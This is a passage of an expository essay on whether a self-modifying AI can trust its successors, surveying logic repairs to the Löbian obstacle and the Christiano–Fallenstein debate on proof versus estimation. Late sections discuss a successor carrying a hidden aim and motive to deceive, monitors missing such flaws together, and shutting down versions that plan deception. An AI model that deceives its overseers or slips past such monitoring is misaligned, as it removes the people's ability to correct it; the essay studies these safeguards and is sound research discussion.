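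At first Davis relied on what mathematicians call the social process. Milawa's logic has few, simple rules, so readers can check an informal argument that each one leads only from truths to truths. Davis and Myreen later gave a formal proof in HOL4, a separate theorem prover with a stronger logic. They defined truth for Milawa formulas in HOL4 and proved that every Milawa rule preserves it. HOL4 can establish the reliability of Milawa for the same reason that T₁ can establish the reliability of T₀.

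They also proved that the kernel's code follows the logic, and that requiring a fidelity claim is enough to make every switch safe. They then wrote a new Lisp system, Jitawa, and proved that its 8,200 lines of machine code run Lisp correctly on a mathematical model of an x86 processor. The combined theorem is that, whatever its input, Milawa either stops with an error message or prints only true theorems. The work on Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years.

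Davis and Myreen list what a determined sceptic could still doubt. There might be a bug in HOL4 or in the software and hardware it ran on. The processor model might be wrong, the operating system might interfere, or a definition might not mean quite what they intended. HOL4 also cannot prove its own soundness, so the proofs ultimately depend on people accepting a well-studied logic. If a pump used this method, its engineers would likewise have to choose T and vouch for it, after which the pump could replace its checker any number of times.

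### Requiring only that the successor keep the same rule

Perhaps a parent could treat its successor's actions in the same way. According to one proposal, the parent need not prove that those actions will be good. It need only prove that the successor will do nothing without a proof in T that the action is safe, and will never create a further successor that lacks these restrictions. The statement to prove is then:

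For every action b, if the successor does b, then □Good(b); and every program the successor installs is under the same restrictions.

The □ stays in place, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle. If the successor contains an unaltered copy of the parent's gate, and nothing can bypass it, the proof may be quite easy. The engineers, who believe that T is sound, can then draw the last inference themselves, as with Milawa, and conclude that every action by every later version will be good.

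So the proposal works if the engineers build it in from the start. It does not help a parent like the one in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper. That parent must prove that each of its actions achieves the goal, and building a successor is an action. The engineers would have to give it a separate rule for building successors, which it would follow without being able to prove that the rule leads to good outcomes.

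Milawa shows that a successor can adopt powerful new rules of inference if it first proves that they lead to no new theorems. The objection that no later version could ever improve its logic is therefore only partly right. Requiring an identical gate would forbid even this kind of improvement, so it is better to require a gate no looser than the old one.

A successor cannot, however, add axioms that strengthen T. Suppose T is Peano arithmetic and a successor adds an axiom that implies Goodstein's theorem. It could then act on conclusions that have no proof in T, which the restriction forbids. The whole line of successors is therefore limited to T, although, unlike agents on the ladder, they never have to give up any of it.

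How much this matters depends on the job. Checking an hourly limit mostly means adding and comparing numbers, which even a modest theory can do. Engineers who want a stronger theory could start with ZFC, which is probably enough for any pump. A system meant to do original work in the foundations of mathematics might well need more than ZFC.

For a pump, the bigger problem is probably that the rule can freeze assumptions about the world along with the logic. If the gate's definition of a safe dose includes a fixed width for the syringe barrel, every later version must keep using that width, even after someone measures the barrel and finds that the width is wrong. The engineers could avoid this by making the width an input that staff can correct, but they can do this only for assumptions they thought of in advance.

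### A successor that only proves theorems

Weaver suggests avoiding delegation another way, by forbidding the second agent to act and using it only to prove theorems. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite. The pump's clever new program might run on a hospital server, searching for better dosing programs and for proofs that they obey the limit. The pump's existing gate would check each proof and control what is installed.

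If the assistant announces that it has proved A, the parent can infer only □A, not A itself, even if it knows exactly how the assistant works. To conclude A, the parent needs the assistant to hand over the proof so it can check each line. Weaver finds this paradoxical, since the parent already knows how the check will turn out.

In practice the arrangement keeps much of the benefit of a cleverer successor, because finding a proof is usually much harder than checking one. Checking can still be slow (Milawa took nine hours at Level 2), so a parent with an assistant would benefit from upgrading its checker first. Even a three-minute check, though acceptable when the pump is installing software, would be too slow if the pump needed a new proof each time a patient pressed the button.

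A short argument may show that a proof of A exists even when the proof itself would be astronomically long, too long to hand over. For these cases Weaver considers changing the parent's rule of action so that whenever A would permit an action, □A permits it too. The engineers would then be deciding that the pump may act on provability. Unlike adding the soundness schema to T, this gives T no new axioms, so T proves nothing new.

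Weaver describes two situations in which the new rule still isn't enough. In one, the parent needs to prove a statement about all numbers, such as "the pump obeys the limit in hour n, for every n". It may be able to prove that T has a separate proof for each hour, but not that T has a single proof covering every hour. In the other, the parent can prove "either A is true or A is provable" but cannot prove either half, and it would need to prove one of them to permit the action.

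Deleting every reference to provability from a theorem and acting on what remains is not a safe way to handle such cases, because Weaver shows that it can turn a truth into a falsehood. Peano arithmetic proves that if it proves its own consistency, then it also proves 0 = 1. Deleting the references to provability leaves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false. A gate that used this rule could make false approvals, whereas a gate without it, in Weaver's two awkward situations, only refuses actions that would have been fine.

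None of this lets the successor act on its own judgement. Weaver says that allowing this would make the problem much harder, because the parent would have to vouch in advance for every judgement the successor might make. Keeping the successor as an assistant avoids this difficulty, but the assistant still chooses which programs to submit. If the specification doesn't rule out some danger, a better assistant may find more dangerous programs that satisfy it, and the old checker will correctly accept their proofs.

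## What do the ways round the self-trust problem cost?

Delegation fails because T cannot prove its own soundness schema. Logicians and AI researchers have therefore tried changing the theory or what the parent has to prove.

### A reserve of thirty theories

The simplest repair is to start high on the ladder of theories, in which each theory can prove the one below it sound. If the engineers start the pump at T₃₀, with ZFC as T₀, its successor can use T₂₉, the next T₂₈, and so on. The thirtieth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve another gate as strong as its own. It can still install a dosing program that has no gate, or a faster checker that accepts nothing the current one would reject.

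The reserve limits the number of generations, but each generation can approve any number of successors. A pump at T₃₀ could approve a hundred successors, all at T₂₉. If the pump replaced its gate once a year, the reserve would last 30 years. A program that rewrote its gate a thousand times a second would use up 30 levels in 0.03 seconds and a million levels in under 17 minutes.

Extra levels require little additional trust, because anyone who believes that ZFC proves only truths has the same reason to accept each level above it. The engineers can also restore the used levels by examining the current version themselves and reinstalling it with T₃₀, but they can't leave the system unattended forever.

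The online essay *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes a looser approach, in which an agent that reasons in a logic L believes that L is sound but holds this belief outside L, as a belief about how L's symbols relate to the world. The agent would revise the belief if experience contradicted it. A commenter objected that such an agent could trust others that used L, but not others that also held the extra belief, and therefore not itself. The essay's author replied that a parent doesn't need its successor to hold the belief. That is right for a successor that only acts on proofs in L, but a successor that must approve its own successors needs the belief too. The parent then needs a further belief to cover that one, which leads to a ladder of beliefs like the earlier ladder of axioms.

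### A sequence with no last theory

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 paper contains two constructions that never run out. Weaver calls them clever, but finds that they have "a nonstandard flavor".

One of them uses an endless sequence of theories W₀, W₁, W₂ and so on. Each Wₙ consists of Peano arithmetic and axioms to this effect:

If no number up to n encodes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, then whatever Wₙ₊₁ proves is true.

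ZF is ZFC without the axiom of choice. For any particular n, Peano arithmetic can decode the numbers up to n and confirm that none encodes a contradiction. So an agent that uses W₅ can prove that W₆ is sound and approve a successor that uses W₆, which can approve one that uses W₇. Every theory in the sequence is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic, and if ZF is consistent, as mathematicians generally believe, the sequence never stops.

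The trouble appears when we add to each Wₙ the assumption that ZF is consistent, which gives a theory Vₙ. Vₙ proves that no number encodes a contradiction in ZF, and therefore that Wₙ₊₁ is sound. It can then prove that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent. If Vₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Wₙ₊₁ would prove that ZF is inconsistent, and since Wₙ₊₁ is sound, ZF would be inconsistent, contrary to the assumption. So every Vₙ proves that Vₙ₊₁ is consistent, and Peano arithmetic can prove that this holds for every n.

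By Löb's theorem, every theory in such a sequence is inconsistent. Let φ be the statement "every Vₙ is inconsistent", and suppose that Peano arithmetic proved φ. Each Vₙ contains Peano arithmetic, so it would prove that Vₙ₊₁ is both consistent and inconsistent. Every Vₙ would then be inconsistent, so φ would be true. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, so Peano arithmetic proves □φ → φ and, by Löb's theorem, φ. Since Peano arithmetic proves only truths, every Vₙ is inconsistent. Adding "ZF is consistent" to Wₙ therefore produces a contradiction, so Wₙ proves that ZF is inconsistent.

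Wₙ proves that some number encodes a contradiction in ZF. That is almost certainly false, but it does not make Wₙ itself inconsistent. For any particular number we name, Wₙ can prove that that number does not encode a contradiction.

The falsehood does no harm to the hourly limit, because any proof of that limit in a consistent theory is correct. It matters when a program has to finish something. A successor might respond to a request for pain relief by searching for a contradiction in ZF and delivering the dose only once it finds one. Wₙ proves that the search ends, so the gate could approve this program as one that always delivers the dose eventually. If ZF is consistent, the patient never gets the dose, and the repair has replaced a refusal with a false approval.

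The engineers could avoid this by weakening the axioms so that each theory asserts only that the next one is consistent. The argument above then fails, because a consistent theory may still prove, falsely, that ZF is inconsistent. All the weakened theories are true if ZF is consistent. They are enough for a condition such as "neither this successor nor any version it installs will exceed the hourly limit", since a finite calculation would reveal any violation, but they give the parent no assurance that a later version will finish a task.

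### Leaving the number of steps open

Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism, the other construction in the 2013 paper, uses the same theory for every generation. The name comes from programming, where it describes code that works for any type of data. Here a single proof works for any value of a number κ.

The theory, P, is Peano arithmetic with a new symbol κ, which stands for a whole number that nobody specifies. For each statement φ(κ), it has the axiom:

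If κ > 0 and P proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

An agent that uses P takes an action only after proving that it will lead to no overdose during the next κ steps. Count as one step the period in which one version is in charge. The parent can approve a successor that follows the same rule as follows:

1. The parent proves directly that there will be no overdose during its own step.
2. The successor will act only if P proves that its action leads to no overdose for κ steps. By the axiom, there will be no overdose for at least κ − 1 steps after the successor takes over.
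3. One step and κ − 1 steps make κ steps. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.

The successor can approve its own successor in exactly the same way, so nothing runs down.

κ has to stay unspecified because fixing it would make P inconsistent. Suppose the engineers added the axiom κ = 30. P would then prove κ = 30, and the axiom above would give κ − 1 = 30, so that κ would also be 31. Even the modest axiom κ ≥ 1 would be fatal. It would lead to κ − 1 ≥ 1, so κ ≥ 2, then κ ≥ 3, and P could prove that this continues until κ is larger than every number, including itself.

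Engineers reasoning outside P can see that it is reliable whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms are trivially true, so everything P proves is true. That makes the axioms true when κ is 1, which makes them true when κ is 2, and so on. The engineers can therefore conclude that an approved successor will be safe for any given number of steps. The agent, reasoning in P, can prove only that the successor is safe for κ steps.

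The method also suits only some conditions. It works for "nothing goes wrong during the next κ steps", which gets easier to satisfy as κ gets smaller, but not for "the pump delivers the dose within κ steps". If κ is 0, the pump must deliver the dose immediately, and a parent that leaves the job to its successor can never prove that it will.

### Reflection in a working theorem prover

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) implements a related method in HOL4, the theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL) that Davis and Myreen used to check Milawa. The method distinguishes the outer logic, in which HOL4 proves things, from an inner copy that the outer logic can reason about. It builds on *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic*, in which Kumar, Arthan and colleagues had HOL4 check a proof that the inner logic is sound, meaning that whatever it proves is true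 in every model (every collection of objects that satisfies its axioms). Fallenstein and Kumar then constructed a model whose objects match those of the outer logic, so that truth in the model amounts to truth outside it.

To do this they had to assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is an uncountable infinite size that cannot be reached by taking all the subsets of a smaller set or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. ZFC cannot prove that there is one, though set theorists commonly study the assumption. With this assumption, about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script, can produce a proof of "if the inner logic proves φ, then φ" for almost any φ, including false ones. Löb's theorem does not prevent this because the outer logic has an assumption that the inner logic lacks.

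Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself. If every new version has to keep the old replacement mechanism, the designers need to show only once that the mechanism is reliable. If a version may change the mechanism, the next version needs the same kind of reflection. The basic method doesn't provide it, because the inner proof cannot use the assumption about the cardinal.

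Fallenstein and Kumar solve this by assuming more nested cardinals. They write Safe(t, v) to mean that version v and all versions descended from it will stay safe through t updates. The gate accepts v only with a proof that, for every t, the existence of t nested cardinals implies Safe(t, v). When the parent relies on that proof, it needs one more cardinal than the proof assumed. But it is also reasoning about one more update, so its own guarantee still assumes one cardinal per update. The same rule therefore works for every generation, and t serves much the same purpose as κ.

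The engineers have to accept that t nested cardinals exist for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar point out that a Mahlo cardinal, which is larger still, would be enough to construct a model where this is true. Understanding an infusion pump doesn't require cardinals this large, and a hospital's safety case wouldn't normally mention them. But with this assumption, the approach could in principle accept a new checker that proves more theorems than the old one, as long as the additional theorems are true, whereas Milawa accepts a new checker only if it proves no new theorems.

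The paper leaves a complete self-modifying system to future work. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the result, mentions difficulties that Fallenstein and Kumar had not expected from the theory. The most important came from a feature of HOL that lets one theorem cover objects of many types. Their next goal was to build toy models of agents inside HOL.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver leaves provability alone and changes what the agent may conclude from it. A sentence is assertible, in this approach, if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. Write A(φ) for "φ is assertible". Weaver's axioms include these:

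- If φ, then A(φ).
- If A(φ → ψ) and A(φ), then A(ψ).
- If A(φ(n)) for every n, then A(φ(n) for every n).

No axiom leads from A(φ) back to φ, because adding one would create a contradiction. Let N be the sentence "N is not assertible". If N were true, it would be assertible by the top axiom, but also not assertible, because that is what N means. So N is false. If A(N) implied N, it would then follow that N isn't assertible. But that is N itself, so N would be both true and false. For statements about assertibility, Weaver also drops the usual rule that every statement is either true or false, because it leads to similar trouble.

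In exchange, the system can prove that all its theorems are assertible, which is close to proving its own soundness. An additional axiom makes the basic axioms assertible, and each step of a proof leads from assertible lines to an assertible line. Weaver then adds a rule for agents that if φ permits an action, A(φ) permits it too. This rule handles the cases in which accepting provability alone was not enough. If T has a separate proof for each hour that the pump obeys the limit in that hour, then each of those statements is assertible, and so is the statement that the pump always obeys the limit. If the parent can prove only "either φ is true or φ is provable", then φ is assertible either way.

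That is enough for an assistant that only proves theorems, but a successor that acts adds a layer. If it acts only after proving that success is assertible, the parent can conclude only that it is assertible that success is assertible. Starting with 30 layers would again allow only 30 generations, because each successor would need one layer fewer than its parent.

Weaver avoids this by writing κ₁, κ₂, κ₃ and so on for the numbers of layers, with axioms stating that each is one more than the next. Ordinary whole numbers can't satisfy all these axioms, because they can't go down by one forever. But a proof can use only finitely many axioms, and ordinary numbers can always satisfy those, so the new axioms don't introduce a contradiction. A parent can then approve an endless line of successors that all reason in the same system, provided it can also prove that each successor will act. Weaver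 admits that this solution is nonstandard, and thinks a standard one is unlikely unless someone changes the problem fundamentally.

With these workarounds, an agent never proves that its action will achieve the goal. It proves only that success is assertible, with "it is assertible that" repeated an unspecified number of times, and the engineers have to decide that this is good enough. Weaver proves that if the base theory is sound, no false statement of arithmetic is assertible, however many ordinary layers we add. If the theory is merely consistent, even "0 = 1 is assertible" may be a theorem, and the gate could approve anything.

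### Limiting the length of proofs

A consistent theory T cannot prove that it contains no contradiction, but it can prove that no proof in T shorter than a million symbols ends in one. Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 how long T's proofs of such statements have to be, and *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (Pudlák, 2016) reviews the answer. Let Con(n) be the statement that no proof in T of length n or less ends in a contradiction. Friedman showed that T's shortest proof of Con(n) has length at least n^ε, for some ε greater than 0. Pudlák proved that for a wide range of theories, including Peano arithmetic and ZF, the length is at most a fixed power of n, up to a constant factor.

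This is far better than checking every text of n symbols, since the number of such texts grows exponentially with n. It is possible because a short proof can contain only formulas of limited complexity. T can define truth for sentences up to a given complexity, though not for all its sentences, and then show that every step of a short proof preserves truth.

Suppose a successor installs later versions only when the proof of the hourly limit has at most n symbols. If one of those proofs were wrong, T could refute its conclusion by calculating a run that breaks the limit. If that calculation took m symbols, T would contain a contradiction of roughly n + m symbols. A parent that can prove Con(n + m) can therefore conclude that the later versions will obey the limit in every run that T can check in m symbols. If checking each second of a run takes 1,000 symbols, m is about 86 million for a one-day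 run and 32 billion for a one-year run.

Critch's theorem about reasoners with limited resources does not rule this out, because it concerns one proof that covers every length limit. Here each limit has a separate proof, which gets longer as the limit rises. If proving Con(N) takes N² symbols, a parent that can write 10¹² symbols can approve successors whose proofs and calculations stay within 10⁶. Those successors need consistency proofs to approve their own successors, and with 10⁶ symbols they can only approve ones limited to 10³. TheAIs limited to 10³ can only approve successors limited to about 32. In the best cases Pudlák describes, the proof's length grows only in proportion to N, so the limits might shrink much more slowly.

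According to *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020), there is an efficient method for constructing proofs of these statements, and a weak theory of arithmetic can prove that the method works for every n. T still cannot prove the single statement that covers every length.

A parent would find it harder to vouch for a successor with a stronger theory. Pudlák conjectures that if the stronger theory can prove the weaker one consistent, then no fixed power of n bounds the length of the weaker theory's proofs that the stronger one has no contradiction of length n or less. Proving this would also prove that P ≠ NP, a well-known open problem in computer science. *The Consistency of Arithmetic (2018)* considers someone who accepts only a very weak theory and wants reassurance about Peano arithmetic. If a similar conjecture is true, any proof we could show them would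 rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself.

Small increases in strength may not require very long proofs. *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) shows that Peano arithmetic has reasonably short proofs of this kind for a slightly stronger theory, which adds "slow consistency", a weakened statement of Peano arithmetic's consistency.

### Not always knowing what one knows

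The proof of Löb's theorem needs Rule 3, that whatever is provable is provably provable. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, tries to avoid the theorem by dropping the corresponding principle about knowledge, that whoever knows something knows that they know it. The paper presents two logics in which knowledge is always true and beliefs are consistent. In one, an agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement, and the other relaxes this condition. The paper gives no theorem about approving successors for either logic.

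This does not seem to help a proof gate. Rule 3 is a fact about proofs, and the engineers cannot drop it. The logics also have a problem with self-reference, which arises from a sentence K that means "this agent does not know K". If the agent knew K, then K would be true, so the agent would not know it. Hence the agent does not know K, which is what K means, so we have proved K. But both logics include the rule that the agent knows whatever the logic proves, so the agent knows K. The proof of this contradiction, a version of the knower paradox, does not use the principle that Ahrenbach gave up. The logics avoid the contradiction only if the agent cannot form the sentence K, but Ahrenbach wants them to describe agents that can.

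### Agents that compare expected utilities

Demski and colleagues replace proof with probability. Their agents follow updateless decision theory, which recommends whatever action the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask the agent for 10 dollars. If it lands tails, they give the agent 100 dollars, but only if they predict that it would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying after heads is worth 45 dollars on average. An agent that decides only after seeing heads will refuse, so it would have done better to rewrite itself beforehand. An updateless agent pays and has no need to rewrite itself.

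The paper calls an agent trusting if it does not prefer to modify its later self. One version of the theory chooses a complete policy in advance, and the result is then easy to prove. But this hardly counts as trust, because the later self has nothing left to decide. In the more interesting version, the agent chooses each response separately. The theorem is that such an agent never strictly prefers an action that modifies itself, given five assumptions:

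- A modification changes the response to only one observation, and cannot trigger further modifications.
- Modifying a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to modify it when the new response was already in place.
- The agent's estimate of how well its later choice will turn out is at least as high as the value of the best choice.
- The best response in one situation stays the best when the agent considers it together with its response in another.
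- The agent is certain that it follows its own decision rule.

The proof shows that a modification forcing a particular later response gains nothing. Forcing that response is worth no more than the best combination of an action now and a response later. By the assumptions, that combination is worth no more than acting now and leaving the later choice to the agent's usual rule.

The assumption about combining responses is necessary because an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must choose between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased before the second. It gets 10 dollars for choosing green both times, 5 dollars for choosing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to choose red the other time, it chooses red now. It then gets 5 dollars, when it could have got 10 by forcing itself to choose green both times.

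Demski and colleagues consider the assumption about estimates rather strong. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The agent must also reason about its own expectations, which requires a framework they do not supply. They describe their results as sketches and end with conjectures about agents that have limited time to think.

Even if all its assumptions hold, the theorem doesn't determine which successor a gate should approve. An agent whose choices are already the best by its own estimates has nothing to gain from a better program. A real pump with a software fault would benefit from one, but its engineers can't use the theorem to identify a program that fixes the fault.

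An unsigned follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, relaxes the assumption about estimates. If the agent's estimate is wrong by at most ε, a modification can look better than the alternatives by at most ε. Other errors, such as misjudging which response is best, add to this bound. The paper also proves that, for an agent that learns, the average advantage of modifying itself falls to zero over time.

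An agent can have a low average error and still make serious mistakes. Suppose it badly overrates a modification at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. After a million steps it has made only 20 mistakes and its average error is close to zero, but one of those mistakes might have removed the hourly limit.

The follow-up also needs a further condition. It may be that the agent's choices in different situations are independent of one another, that the agent settles for the best result within a restricted set of situations, or that it keeps trying every combination of responses, though less and less often. For a pump connected to a patient, those combinations would include the dangerous ones. The results still cover only modifications that change a single response, and they assume that the agent and its successor share one system of beliefs. How to handle a successor with its own beliefs remains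 open.

### What a builder could use

| Repair | What it lets a parent approve | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Thirty theories, each stronger than the last | Thirty generations of successors | Engineers must refill the reserve |
| Endless sequence, each theory asserting the next is sound | Every generation | Each theory proves that ZF is inconsistent, so the gate may approve programs that never finish |
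| Endless sequence, each theory asserting the next is consistent | Every generation, if a finite calculation would reveal any violation | No assurance that a program finishes its task |
| Parametric polymorphism | Every generation, for κ steps | Only people can conclude that safety has no time limit; deadlines don't fit |
| Nested cardinals in HOL4 (Fallenstein and Kumar) | Every generation, for t updates | Very strong assumptions about infinite sets |
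| Assertibility (Weaver) | Every generation | Agents act without proving that they will succeed |
| Consistency up to a length limit (Pudlák) | Successors that use only short enough proofs | Long proofs, and limits that may shrink with each generation |
| Knowledge without introspection (Ahrenbach) | Nothing shown so far | The agent may not know what it knows |
| Expected utility (Demski and colleagues) | Keeping its present decision rule | Five strong assumptions, and no way to pick out a better successor |
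| Expected utility with learning | The same, on average over time | Occasional large errors, and in one version endless experiments |

The reserve of theories is the easiest repair to use today. Its axioms are simple to write, an ordinary proof checker can handle them, and a hospital could refill the reserve whenever it services the pump. For a system that must replace itself indefinitely without servicing, the endless sequence based on consistency is a good choice if the specification only forbids things, as the hourly limit does. Parametric polymorphism covers similar conditions with a single theory. Builders who want to try it can start from Fallenstein and Kumar's software but would have to write the rest of the gate themselves.

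## Would a capable system need a proof that it can trust its successor?

All these repairs have drawbacks, and there is little reason to accept them if a capable system can judge its successors well enough without proof. People make such judgements all the time. An engineer who installs new pump software may have tested it and seen how earlier versions performed, but hasn't proved anything about the reasoning of the people who wrote it. In 2013 researchers working with MIRI argued that a system that rewrites itself many times would need something much stronger than this kind of evidence, but Paul Christiano, who also worked on AI safety, thought it probably wouldn't.

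### The case for proof

In *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems*, Muehlhauser (2013) asked Fallenstein whether practical AI would run on logic and proofs. Fallenstein replied that no realistic AI could prove that its actions would turn out well, because it would be uncertain about too many things. But a system that has to keep the same goals through billions of rewrites must have only a tiny chance of error at each one. The only way Fallenstein knew of to become that confident was formal proof checked by a computer. The system would prove how a program behaves on ideal hardware, then use probability and error correction to allow for faults in real chips.

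In Fallenstein's view, testing could not replace proof because the effects of an early rewrite have to remain good after the system has become far more intelligent than people and spread through the solar system, and a young system can't simulate that future.

Fallenstein wanted more certainty about some parts of a system than others. A system can recover from misreading an image, so its image processing can use methods that tend to work. An error in the code that checks future rewrites is more serious, because the system relies on that code to catch errors.

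Muehlhauser objected that formal verification scaled badly and took many hours of human labour. Fallenstein expected future AIs to manage it, because they would not tire of writing out long chains of dull lemmas and because designers could give them intuitions about code that translate easily into formal proofs.

### Judging a successor by ordinary estimation

Christiano's essay on the website Arbital, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, begins with an agent A that shares our values and estimates any quantity as well as we do. A is considering whether to build another agent, B. How well things will go if B exists is one more quantity for A to estimate. If B has the same goals, A will understand that B's existence tends to be good, and it will not predictably overrate or underrate B. (The expected-utility theorem of Demski and colleagues is a formal relative of this argument.)

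The pump's running program could use a new version's design, the record of earlier versions and the results of trials to estimate the risk of an overdose at, say, one in 10,000. It would not need the soundness schema for this, because it would be treating the successor's judgement as evidence that might be wrong.

Christiano thinks people trust themselves in much the same way, because they have seen how reliable they are, not because of any axiom. An agent should likewise treat its own judgement like the opinion of a wise colleague, which new information can override. For example, an agent might learn that it has given 49 percent to the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 50 percent". It can then change its mind and start to believe the sentence, whereas a formal theory cannot take back a theorem.

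Fallenstein doubted that probability would make the problem disappear. Löb's theorem belongs to a family of results about self-reference, which includes Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will run forever. Similar arguments also cause trouble for simple kinds of probabilistic reasoning. Christiano admitted that it was still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy, or what framework could describe that knowledge. But he expected that researchers would need the answer to build human-level AI at all, so they would probably find it along the way.

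He gave a similar answer to the worry that an AI might lack some valid pattern of reasoning, regard it as a mistake, and build successors that also reject it. He argued that an effective reasoner will adopt whatever patterns lead to correct predictions. This doesn't help a proof gate with a fixed theory, which will keep rejecting the same proofs no matter how often their conclusions turn out to be correct.

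### Tens of changes or billions?

The more changes a system makes, the more confident it needs to be in each one. If the risks are independent, a 99 percent chance that none of n changes goes wrong requires a risk of about 0.01/n per change.

Christiano thinks talk of billions of changes is misleading. Ten improvements of 30 percent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then it is so much better at designing AI that the original designers' work is obsolete. He thinks the relevant number of changes is in the tens, even in the most extreme case.

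| Number of changes | Total gain at 30 percent each | Failure rate per change that leaves a 99 percent chance of no failure | Faultless trials needed to support that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14-fold | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 190-fold | 1 in 2,000 | 6,000 |
| 30 | 2,600-fold | 1 in 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 79 | Billionfold | 1 in 7,900 | 24,000 |
| 1 billion | – | 1 in 100 billion | 300 billion |

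The last column is the number of independent trials without a failure that would give us 95 percent confidence in the rate beside it. At one trial a second, 9,000 trials take two and a half hours and 300 billion take about 9,500 years. So experience could give us the confidence needed for 30 changes, but not for a billion. Even for 30 changes, though, the trials have to resemble the situations the successor will face, and Fallenstein's point about the solar system is that they might not.

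A system might improve itself through a huge number of small edits. Christiano suggests installing them in batches that each raise its speed by 30 percent, which he calculates would slow progress by less than 25 percent. While the system prepares a batch, it works at a speed of 1. If it installed every edit immediately, its speed would rise gradually to 1.3, so it would still need at least 1/1.3, or 77 percent, of the time to do the same work. If the speed rose in step with the work done, it would need about 87 percent of the time, and batching would slow progress by only 13 percent.

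Batching reduces the number of approvals, but a batch of a million edits could still contain a million independent mistakes. Christiano replies that ordinary software updates also consist of many small features, and that related changes tend to fail together.

A system could still make many changes for reasons unrelated to capability. If it runs for centuries, it will have to fix faults and adapt to new hardware long after it has stopped getting much more capable. Since 79 gains of 30 percent are enough for a billionfold improvement, nearly all of a billion changes would have to be either this kind of maintenance or tiny improvements. Christiano points out that a change with only a small benefit is also easier to supervise, because the old version is nearly as capable as the new one.

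### When failures share a cause

Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the method for reviewing changes has a hidden flaw, and that the flaw, if it exists, ruins one change in 1,000. Each change then has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong. Over 30 changes the total risk is about 0.03 percent, the same as if the failures were independent. Over a billion changes, independent failures at that rate would make at least one failure practically certain, but in this case there is still a 99 percent chance that the method has no flaw and nothing ever goes wrong.

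In a comment that Muehlhauser quoted to Fallenstein, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford, proposed using this effect. He suggested that the right tool was a martingale, a mathematical model of a fair game. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar, makes only fair bets and never borrows has at most a 1 percent chance of reaching 100 dollars, however long the game lasts. An AI could similarly be given a danger score that starts at 1, with 100 meaning catastrophe. If no change raises the expected score, the chance of catastrophe is at most 1 percent after any number of changes, even though individual changes carry some risk.

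Fallenstein agreed that this allowed slightly larger risks at some steps. But at most steps somebody still has to be extremely confident that the change is safe enough, and the martingale doesn't provide that confidence.

Proofs in a single theory also share a possible cause of failure, but the earlier arithmetic still applies to any remaining independent risk. If a shared flaw accounts for half of the 1 percent allowance, the independent risk per change must stay below about 1 in 6,000 for 30 changes, or 1 in 200 billion for a billion changes.

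### Watching the successor at work

Christiano worries most about a bug that leaves a program behaving almost exactly as intended, but with a slightly different aim and a motive to hide it. He thinks programmers are much less likely to create this very specific kind of bug by accident than an ordinary one. Earlier versions can watch a successor as it works, and could even monitor the calculation by which it decides whether deception would benefit it. He also thinks one unexpected situation is unlikely to make several supervising systems fail at once.

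This depends on how different the supervisors are. Suppose one change in ten has a dangerous flaw, and three supervisors each miss 5 percent of such flaws. If their misses are independent, one change in 80,000 is flawed and gets past all three. If they all miss the same flaws, one in 200 does, and the chance of making 30 changes without letting a dangerous flaw through is only 86 percent. Supervisors that are earlier versions of the same program might well miss the same flaws.

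Commenters on *Another take on agent foundations* had a similar dispute. One expected most bad changes to make an AI less effective without making it dangerous. OpenAI's game-playing bots, for example, once had a bug that penalised them for reaching level 25. A careful AI could try a change on a copy of itself and undo it if the results were poor. Another commenter asked what would happen if the change affected how the AI evaluates changes. Eurisko, an early program that modified its own rules, sometimes crippled itself so badly that its programmer had to restart it. If a new version of the pump software miscounts overdoses, it may pass every test it later runs on itself.

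### Leaving the problem to the AI

Christiano argues that even if self-improvement requires very high reliability, people need not work out in advance how to achieve it. A human-level AI would be as good as people at assessing reliability, and could do the work when needed. He takes more seriously the worry that careful developers will refuse risky changes while their competitors move ahead quickly, but doubts that early research would save the careful developers much time.

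Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that AIs that could improve themselves will probably choose not to, because they have the same reasons to fear more capable systems as people do. If so, an AI that relies on estimation may also refuse its successors, for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Salib allows for exceptions, such as AIs that don't recognise the danger or that find a way to keep their successors' goals aligned with their own.

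Christiano's essay changed Fallenstein's mind about a good deal. In *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, Fallenstein (2014) accepts that an AI might safely make ten or twenty improvements of 30 percent if earlier versions monitored later ones and shut down any that began planning to deceive them. The resulting AI, 13 or 190 times as capable as the original, could then develop a method reliable enough for much longer and more radical self-improvement. Fallenstein did not think monitoring alone could be trusted for this later stage.

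The plan also needs a first agent that shares our values, reasons as well as we do, and has a design clean enough for its makers to understand. Fallenstein mainly doubted whether anyone could be confident, in the time available, that such an agent would reason well about problems unlike those in its tests. The makers could not follow in detail how it checked agents several generations later, or run a hundred intelligence explosions to count how many went well.

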